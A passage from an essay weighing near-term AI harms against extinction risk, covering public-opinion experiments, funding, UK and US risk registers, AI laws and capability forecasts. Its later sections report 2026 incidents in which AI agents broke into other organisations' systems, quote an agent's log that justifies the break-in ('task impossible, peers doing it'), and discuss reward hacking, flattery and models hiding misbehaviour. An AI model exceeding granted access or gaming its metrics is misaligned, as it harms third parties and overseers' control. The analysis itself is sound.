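| **Likelihood, 1 to 10** | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact, 1 to 10** | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what distraction would cause. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the critics' claim, just misses the usual threshold and didn't recur in the third experiment.

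In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the results as showing that warnings of extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms. The first experiment supports this reading, but the later ones don't confirm it. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

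Even this is a weak test. Participants could give both dangers a nine, so they didn't have to choose between them. They answered right after one short reading, whereas the critics are worried about months of coverage. They also answered alone, whereas Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes how attention could be scarce across a whole society. People and institutions can attend to only so much, and they take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so everyone may end up focusing on the same thing. An experiment on isolated readers could miss this effect completely.

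A commenter on Mowshowitz's post adds that the finding doesn't show the reverse, that concern about immediate harms leaves concern about extinction intact. Someone who thinks the real problem with AI is bias might be content for companies to build superintelligence as long as it isn't biased. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, so the data could help answer this question too.

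### Coxon and the break-ins

Critics of extinction talk can make a stronger case from the news of 2026. That summer, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had gone online without permission and done things nobody had approved, including the attack on Hugging Face. These were documented failures of existing systems, yet they made few headlines. After Coxon resigned on 8 September, national news programmes were soon interviewing him about human extinction.

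The economist Noah Smith points out in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Coxon's warning wasn't new. Hinton had left Google in 2023 over similar fears, and several researchers had since left OpenAI. But this time Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences.

The prediction probably got more coverage than the attacks because hackers break into companies all the time and these attacks did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas anyone can understand the claim that AI may kill them. If the press works like this, people who want better defences against hackers will struggle to be heard over people who predict extinction.

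But the order of events makes this weak evidence of crowding out. The break-ins had already failed to attract much notice weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have pushed them out of the news, and it may have brought them back. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions published later that month, describes the hacks near the top, straight after the resignation. Smith thinks the Hugging Face attack may also have helped Coxon's warning spread. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the attack as one reason for calling for a slowdown.

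There is also very little public priority for either concern to take from the other. In Gallup's polls, about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, far fewer than name the cost of living. If everyone stopped talking about extinction, present AI harms could gain at most that half a percent.

Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 73 per cent for the price of food and consumer goods and 74 per cent for petrol and energy. According to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers.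 Most of the public evidently wants both, although the pollsters didn't make anyone choose between them.

Fear for jobs has also grown. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This fear rose even though researchers issued many warnings about extinction that year, but nobody knows whether it would have risen more without them.

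Public priorities can change quickly after a disaster. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as their top concern, and less than 1 per cent did in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). If an AI system plainly caused an accident, all concerns about AI could rise at once.

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that their campaigns need to draw on near-term worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting campaigns. They wrote before Coxon's resignation, which showed that such a warning can spread, but not that it can keep people involved. Transformer's *The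 AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, some with signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH". An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. A large crowd worried about jobs would have helped the organisers more than the small one that came.

### Money and political influence

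Acemoglu's defenders might say that the two kinds of risk compete for money even if they don't compete for concern. Alexander agrees that causes compete when one funder has money set aside for both. He recalls an article arguing that money for disabled people should pay for support rather than research into cures. But no general AI fund was paying for research on superintelligence in 2021. The money came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which exists to prevent disasters as large as those superintelligence might cause. Alexander expected that if the fund gave up on AI, it would spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Acemoglu would have had a better chance of getting money from people who already cared about unemployment.

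This argument is persuasive about donors who choose a cause because of its size. It doesn't cover a government research agency with a fixed AI budget or a company with one safety team, which are much more like the emperor's treasury.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. In this argument, such talk is a distraction because it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

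Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down the dangers. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Even where the effects are real, rules for today's systems may also reduce the later danger, so one kind of regulation needn't come at the expense of the other.

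They also cite a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown since warnings of extinction became prominent that spring, and that organisations working on present harms were still getting grants. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled.

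Figures like these rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a smaller loss, because grants might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, and foundations often take months to change direction. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Still, the co-authors concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased material out of training data may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

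In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Narayanan and two co-authors wrote that other AI risks were as important as extinction and "much more urgent". In 2025, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the fear of distraction had proved mistaken both for individuals' opinions, which the Zurich experiments measured, and for the influence of groups that lobby for laws. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety and ethics groups had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

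Mowshowitz suspects that any damage goes the other way. He thinks the campaign for AI ethics made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and many in Congress that it was hard to get a hearing for warnings about extinction. Yet these people were very willing to discuss the danger once someone could explain it to them. This is his impression of Washington politics, and he offers no systematic evidence for it.

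A legislature's time is probably the scarcest of these resources, and researchers have studied it least. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, accepts that the Zurich results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

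### Two groups of researchers

Researchers on AI safety and AI ethics mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 papers of 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one field.

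That makes the fields sound more separate than they are. By the same keywords, 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general, not from a quarrel over AI.

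A gap between the fields doesn't show that they compete. They might draw on separate groups of people, as Alexander's donors draw on separate funds. Or students might choose between them at the start of their careers, so that each field loses the students the other recruits. But many of these students could also get jobs making AI more powerful, and if they would otherwise do that, neither field loses when the other recruits them. Neither field dominated these conferences, where Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

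Some research is useful for both kinds of risk. People who study what happens inside a model may hope to catch it deceiving its makers, and an auditor could use the same methods to find out why it treats some applicants unfairly. Price has this kind of overlap in mind when he recommends a joined-up approach to short-term and long-term risks.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) objects that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers already fixing today's systems and can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. But she and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. The review misses a lot of work on superintelligence, which researchers often publish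 online without peer review. Even so, the count suggests that her complaint applies more to speeches and newspaper columns than to most safety researchers' work at the time.

### Evidence that would settle it

To make people choose, researchers could show participants warnings of extinction over several weeks, then give each of them $10 to divide among three charities: one working on present AI harms, one on future AI risks and one on something unrelated. The critics would be right about individuals if the warnings led people to give less to the charity for present AI harms, and wrong if the money came from the unrelated charity instead. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the dangers and to sign a petition, but they focus on the ratings in their article.

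Coxon's resignation could be used to test for crowding out in the press, because he didn't time it to coincide with news about deepfakes or wrongful arrests. Someone could count the articles on present AI harms in the months before and after 8 September 2026, and compare them with articles on another technology. A lasting fall in the number of articles on present harms, not just in their share of coverage, would be better evidence of crowding out than any the critics have produced so far.

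It is hard to tell whether work on near-term and long-term risks competes for money and people, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Funders know which applicants they narrowly rejected, and what those applicants did next would be useful evidence. If researchers who just miss a grant to study superintelligence usually move to work on bias, the two fields compete for them, but not much if they join AI companies or study pandemics instead.

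Crowding out would be hardest to study in legislatures. A researcher could check whether bills on present harms stall more often in sessions when committees spend many hours on catastrophic risk. But legislators alarmed about catastrophic risk may spend more time on AI overall, and they may add a rule about deepfakes to a bill they would never have written otherwise.

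## How do governments divide their effort between the two?

Governments usually divide their effort between near-term and long-term risks through several smaller decisions rather than one. The result depends on how far ahead officials look when they rank dangers, which department pays, what voters reward, and which harms a law covers. The first factor is easy to examine in the United Kingdom because the government publishes its method for ranking dangers.

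### How the UK ranks dangers

The UK Government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and pandemics.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown germ, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. They then estimate how likely the scenario is and give it a score.

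| Likelihood score | Chance that the scenario happens within the time window |
|---|---|
| **1** | Below 0.2 per cent |
| **2** | 0.2 to 1 per cent |
| **3** | 1 to 5 per cent |
| **4** | 5 to 25 per cent |
| **5** | Above 25 per cent |

A second score, for impact, runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and base the score on the most severe consequences. The pandemic gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes it one of the most serious risks on the list.

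The time window is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. This makes the scores harder to compare. If an accident and an attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the accident has a 9.6 per cent chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4 per cent chance over two years and scores 3.

The impact scale also stops at 5, or catastrophic. A national power cut already gets that score, so human extinction couldn't score higher. Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six by 2100, comes to about 1 per cent over five years if the risk is spread evenly. An official who accepted that estimate would give extinction a likelihood of 2 or 3 and rank it below the pandemic.

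A danger that depends on technology nobody can build within five years would score 1 or stay off the list, however likely it was after that. A Byzantine official looking five years ahead in 1400 could reasonably have given the lowest score to cannon breaching Constantinople's walls. That happened in 1453, so it wouldn't have fallen within a five-year window until 1448.

### Risks that don't fit the grid

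According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials list a representative range of risks, rather than every risk, so that they can plan for the consequences many risks share. For example, a hospital needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cuts off the electricity. Stockpiles and response teams help a country through many unforeseen disasters, but only if enough of its government survives to use them.

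Since 2025 the UK government has assessed "chronic" risks separately from the sudden ones on its main register. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes chronic risks as longer-term challenges that can erode the economy, security or people's way of life, and that can make sudden emergencies more likely. AI is one of them, along with climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Departments have to explain how chronic risks affect the sudden ones on the main register. AI appears on that register mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

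This separate analysis suits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but a sudden takeover by a superintelligence fits neither list well, because it would not be gradual and nobody has the evidence to put it in one of the five likelihood bands.

New entries also tend to follow events. The 2026 register includes a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global computer outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water infrastructure, which draws on reported attacks on the sector. Officials revised the entry on power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from disasters elsewhere makes sense, but a speculative risk can't get onto the register this way because nobody has seen it happen.

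### The Lords' complaints

In October 2020, the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine how the UK government assessed and planned for risks. The committee heard from 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the government's classified risk assessment. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), concluded that the government's system was biased against unlikely but severe risks and failed to account for long-term ones.

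At that time officials looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended this by arguing that longer forecasts are less certain. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Hargreaves was right about the uncertainty, but even a vague warning about a risk six years away is more useful than no warning.

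The committee also doubted the likelihood scores. It found that estimates for some risks, especially attacks, could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to move a risk from 2 to 4 on today's scale. Its members worried that a neat grid gave ministers false confidence about which dangers deserved priority.

Another complaint was that officials assessed dangers one at a time. Jim Hall, an engineer who studies infrastructure, told the committee that about 15 per cent of homes in the country are at risk of flooding, but 60 per cent depend on infrastructure that is at risk. Someone who counts only the homes at risk of flooding will miss most of the people who could lose their electricity or water.

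The committee wanted the government to spend less effort on forecasting particular disasters and more on general resilience. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a chief risk officer, to audit departments' plans and publish independent assessments, and a spending target based on the office's findings. In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government said it agreed with the spirit of the report. It then made considerable changes to its risk assessment, but much smaller changes to who is in charge.

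| | When the Lords reported | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time window** | Two years | Five years, or two for attacks |
| **Impact score** | An average across kinds of harm | Depends on the most severe harm |
| **Chronic risks** | In the main assessment | A separate analysis |
| **Public register** | A simplified public version | Based directly on the classified assessment since 2023 |
| **Responsibility** | One lead department for each risk | The same |

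In September 2022 the Cabinet Office separated its preparedness staff from its crisis staff, so that an emergency wouldn't take everyone away from planning. According to the UK Government (2023), this gave both tasks more stability. But the new Resilience Directorate is part of the government whose plans it examines, so it isn't the independent auditor the Lords had in mind. In a parliamentary debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, a critic objected that keeping lead departments spreads responsibility too widely and leaves nobody in charge.

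Ministers had also set neither a goal nor an acceptable level of risk for extreme weather, according to PreventionWeb's *Government resilience*, which summarises an official audit of the government's preparations. Without these, a department can't tell whether it has spent enough on flood defences, let alone compare them with work on a danger that may never occur.

### A longer view in Washington

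The United States took a longer view in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one serious enough to significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could lead to human extinction. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to collect expert estimates of both risks over the next 30 years and forecast whether they will rise or fall in the next ten years. The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies as sources of these risks.

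In the first assessment, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis and colleagues (2024) chose AI as the emerging technology and concluded that overall catastrophic risk would probably increase over the following decade. They considered, in part, how AI could make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. They could estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes using records of past impacts and eruptions, but had no comparable records for AI.

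A 30-year window would have included the Ottoman cannon by 1423, giving the Byzantines three decades to prepare. It also lets officials discuss technology that doesn't exist yet. But looking further ahead doesn't produce the missing evidence, and an assessment doesn't oblige Congress to spend anything. The Act also calls for plans to keep civilians safe after a catastrophe, which could be useful even if nobody can say which catastrophe is most likely.

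### Why preparation loses votes

A government may understand a danger well and still not prepare for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in each U.S. county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

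One explanation is that people notice relief cheques but not the damage that preparation prevents. An election study can't prove that voters were thinking this way, and relief money doesn't reach counties at random. The $15 is also an average, so a particular flood wall may return less. The Lords committee cited research that found a lower average, with benefits about four times the cost of reducing disaster risk. Even that return suggests governments spend too little on preparation.

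These voters rewarded help after a disaster over protection from the next one. Neglect of the distant future doesn't explain this, since hurricanes and floods are near-term risks. This hurts both near-term and long-term preparation, but probably long-term preparation more, because a politician who prepares for a flood may at least still be in office when it comes.

Several of the Lords' witnesses thought ministers had the same incentives. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, pointed out that any one major disaster is unlikely during a single government's term, and that preparing for a disaster that never comes may look like waste. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that even a minister for resilience could solve the problem, because that minister would have to persuade the prime minister and the chancellor to "spend more on something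 that is not happening" and less on problems they already face.

The committee also criticised the Treasury's method of discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At the standard rate when the committee reported, preventing £100 million of damage in 50 years' time counted as about £20 million today. A programme that prevented the same amount of damage every year for 50 years would keep about 47 per cent of its undiscounted value. Discounting therefore lowers the value of long-term work most, as the hazard rate did when the health programme took 50 years to start. The Treasury discounts because people in 50 years will probably be richer and money has other uses in the meantime. The first reason fails if the danger is a collapse that would leave those people much poorer.

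### Before and after COVID-19

The British government knew that a pandemic was likely. Its 2017 risk register gave both pandemic flu and emerging infectious diseases a likelihood of 4 out of 5. The government expected flu to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the reasonable worst case, but thought a new disease, such as a coronavirus, might kill up to 100. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the committee's report, the committee's chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, contrasted the estimate of 100 with the roughly 211,000 Covid deaths by then.

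A lack of imagination explains only part of this. In 2016 officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. They identified several of the problems that COVID-19 would later raise, including when to quarantine people and what protective equipment staff would need. The same year they rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. A disaster specialist who took part told the Lords committee that Brexit left little will to act on the lessons. The government published a biological security strategy in 2018, but only one of its 48 pages covered how to carry it out.

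Yet in 2019 an international index ranked Britain second in the world for health security. Pandemics had a known mechanism and a long record, and officials ranked them near the top of their list of risks. Britain's case casts doubt on the assumption that governments will look after near-term risks and that only speculative ones need advocates.

International panels described the same pattern elsewhere. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert body convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in *A World at Risk* that governments had long swung between panic and neglect. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reported in *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021) that many countries had wasted February 2020 by waiting to see what happened. It also criticized governments for ignoring the advice of earlier reviews.

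The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, similarly found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended considering a wider range of scenarios and rehearsing a pandemic response at least every three years. The UK Government (2025) has since described internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which set out what the Cabinet Office and the lead department must do. If followed, these plans should reduce the kind of confusion seen in early 2020.

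Funding has followed too, with Defence Online (2026) reporting around £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. The money came after the disaster, as one would expect from Healy and Malhotra's findings. But planning has also become broader. The main pandemic scenario is now an unknown germ, which should make it harder for officials to prepare only for flu.

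### Separate AI laws for separate harms

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes different duties for the two kinds of risk. One set covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps police identify suspects. Companies that supply these systems must check the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules address the harms that concern Acemoglu and many other critics of the focus on long-term risks.

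The other set covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. To comply, many developers use a code of practice under which they consider whether a model could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons.

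The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most duties for high-risk uses were also due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The EU can therefore now fine a developer for neglecting catastrophic risks, but the Act's main protections for people such as applicants rejected by biased software have not yet begun.

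Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, rather than to put long-term risks first. It takes longer to write standards for everything from school admissions to border control than to agree on a code with a few large developers. The Act's bans on some uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Its definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so enforcement against large models isn't only about extinction.

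American states have separated the two more sharply. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

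New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, SB 315.

An accident with fifty casualties is terrible but far short of extinction, so these laws address disasters between the everyday and the existential. That focus is close to Alexander's joke that everyone should worry only about medium-term risks. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still vote for the laws, because a cyberattack on a hospital network is easy to imagine.

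The words "single incident" matter just as much. If a model caused one death in each of 1,000 separate incidents, none would meet California's threshold. A slow loss of trust in courts or elections wouldn't meet it either, so the definition also leaves out most of what Kasirzadeh means by accumulative risk.

Critics object that laws like these ignore the people AI is harming now. SB 53 may lead developers to prepare for a biological attack, but it doesn't help a woman whom hiring software rejects because of her age. Defenders reply that other laws cover such harms. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

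The reply is right that a law on biological weapons doesn't have to cover hiring, just as a fire code doesn't have to cover food poisoning. But leaving hiring to other laws works only if those laws are effective. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish audits for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers so much discretion to decide whether it applies to them that outsiders can't tell who is breaking it.

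Separate laws can draw on the same resources. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53 and also handles civil rights and consumer protection cases. If the legislature adds duties without adding staff, lawyers who investigate a developer's safety plan may have less time for a discrimination complaint.

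## Does the gunpowder comparison fit artificial intelligence?

The new American laws treat an AI catastrophe as possible within a few years, while the catastrophe in the parable is more than five centuries away. Anyone who applies the story to the AI of 2021 has to assume that the dangerous version of the technology is centuries away, that nobody knows how it would cause a disaster, and that therefore nothing people do now can help. Dionysus told a story in which these assumptions were true of gunpowder, but he didn't argue that they were true of AI and left readers to make the comparison. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check the assumptions.

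### How far away is it?

When Alexander reprinted the parable, a reader called Souf asked for a convincing argument that AI could match people within about 50 years. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander admitted he had nothing that would satisfy a court. He pointed to researchers who extrapolated the growing abilities of computers and usually got a date around mid-century. He also thought human brains look like much bigger rat brains, so bigger versions of existing learning programs might be enough. He guessed there was at least a 50 per cent chance by 2100.

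Researchers now have better measurements, though they disagree about what the results show. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, its "50 per cent time horizon" is four hours. Such a model still fails half the time on those tasks, so it can't necessarily replace a person for four hours.

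Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. If the trend held, models would manage year-long tasks in about 20 months.

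The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by having a computer check its answers, but a computer can't quickly check whether a research project was worth starting.

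Ramez Naam thinks METR's trend is misleading even about research inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks at work than in tests. He also finds that the length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the trend implied.

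METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, some employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

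Outsiders can't check most of this. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

People draw very different forecasts from this evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is much more cautious. In 2026 its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these figures imply roughly a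 40 per cent chance by 2050. The panel's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Even 2050 is only 29 years after Dionysus told his story, while the practical engineer's cannons took 53 years to bring down Constantinople's walls. The assumption that the dangerous version of AI is centuries away now has little support, and most of the argument is about whether it is a year or a generation away. Human-level AI might still never lead to superintelligence or to a disaster, and the panel's experts give a 20 per cent chance that it won't arrive this century.

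### Bigger cannons or a new physics?

Deiseach suspected that AI researchers were like a Stone Age man trying to build a skyscraper by piling up rocks, which could never work. Alexander expected a fairly straight path, with learning programs becoming more general in stages, from single board games to all games, then to writing and art, then to whole occupations, and finally to agents that pursue larger goals in the world. He put the AI of 2021 at the writing and art stage. If the path was blocked anywhere, he thought it would be at motivation and attention, which might need a breakthrough.

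Acemoglu wrote the same month that AI wasn't even good at facial recognition, language comprehension or problem-solving. By August 2026 he had changed his mind about its abilities. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said you would need to "have your head in the sand" to think that models only produce plausible noise, and he praised their mathematical proofs.

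Developers got this far by building larger and better-trained versions of the kind of learning program Alexander described, which counts against Deiseach's comparison but doesn't refute it. The poor results on judgement may be temporary, or they may show where this approach stops working.

Knowing how AI might become powerful is different from knowing how it might cause a catastrophe. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems against their operators' intentions. People disagree about whether this was a small version of the danger safety researchers had feared or an ordinary security failure.

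In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans thinks the agents' break-in, which nobody ordered, was the familiar danger. He compares it to Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal at everyone's expense. In both cases people specified a goal badly, and a capable system pursued it by means they would have forbidden. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2021 that criminals have always misused tools, but a superintelligence would differ from older technology because it would be a new kind of actor whose ethics people only partly control.

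Acemoglu blames the way these systems are trained. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many approaches, and its developers strengthen whatever earns a high score. The scores measure things like user approval and completed tasks, so the system may learn to flatter users or cheat on the task. In Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he calls the result "distorted intelligence" and sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, rather than a car that wants to take over from its driver.

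A security engineer might not need either theory. If a company gives an unreliable program too much access and too little supervision, some damage is likely, and tighter controls would prevent much of it. This explains how the agents got out better than why they tried, because an ordinary software bug doesn't involve recognizing a rule and making an excuse for breaking it. According to Acemoglu, the agents' reasoning log from the Hugging Face attack contained an acknowledgment that the break-in was outside their intended scope, followed by the justification "task impossible, peers doing it".

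The break-ins are therefore good evidence for the first part of the feared mechanism, in which a system pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means. They are much weaker evidence that AI will try to take lasting control of people. Catastrophe from AI is less speculative than it was in 2021 because people have now seen some of the mechanism, though not the rest.

Acemoglu and Gans agree on many of the problems but not on what to do about them. Acemoglu would confine models to well-defined fields, such as legal work, and judge them by measures that are harder to cheat. Gans objects that this would stop most experiments and leave the rest to a few companies. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people do with one another's faults, but this works only while the problems are small enough to recover from.

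If Acemoglu is right, better training should make this behaviour rarer as models improve. Many safety researchers fear that a more capable system would instead become better at hiding it. A fall in reported incidents would fit either view, so inspectors would need some way to tell whether a system was doing it less or hiding it better.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The best recent case against expecting a catastrophe is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by Thorstad (2026), who also criticised the arithmetic of longtermism. The paper examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with six claims about what will happen by 2070. The table compares these claims with the evidence from 2026.

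| Carlsmith's claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **People will be able to build powerful AI agents** | Agents finish week-long tasks in tests but have poor judgement |
| **They will have strong incentives to do so** | Companies already sell agents |
| **Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive** | The break-ins give some support, but better training might help |
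| **Some unsafe agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways** | Agents took access they weren't given, apparently to finish assigned tasks |
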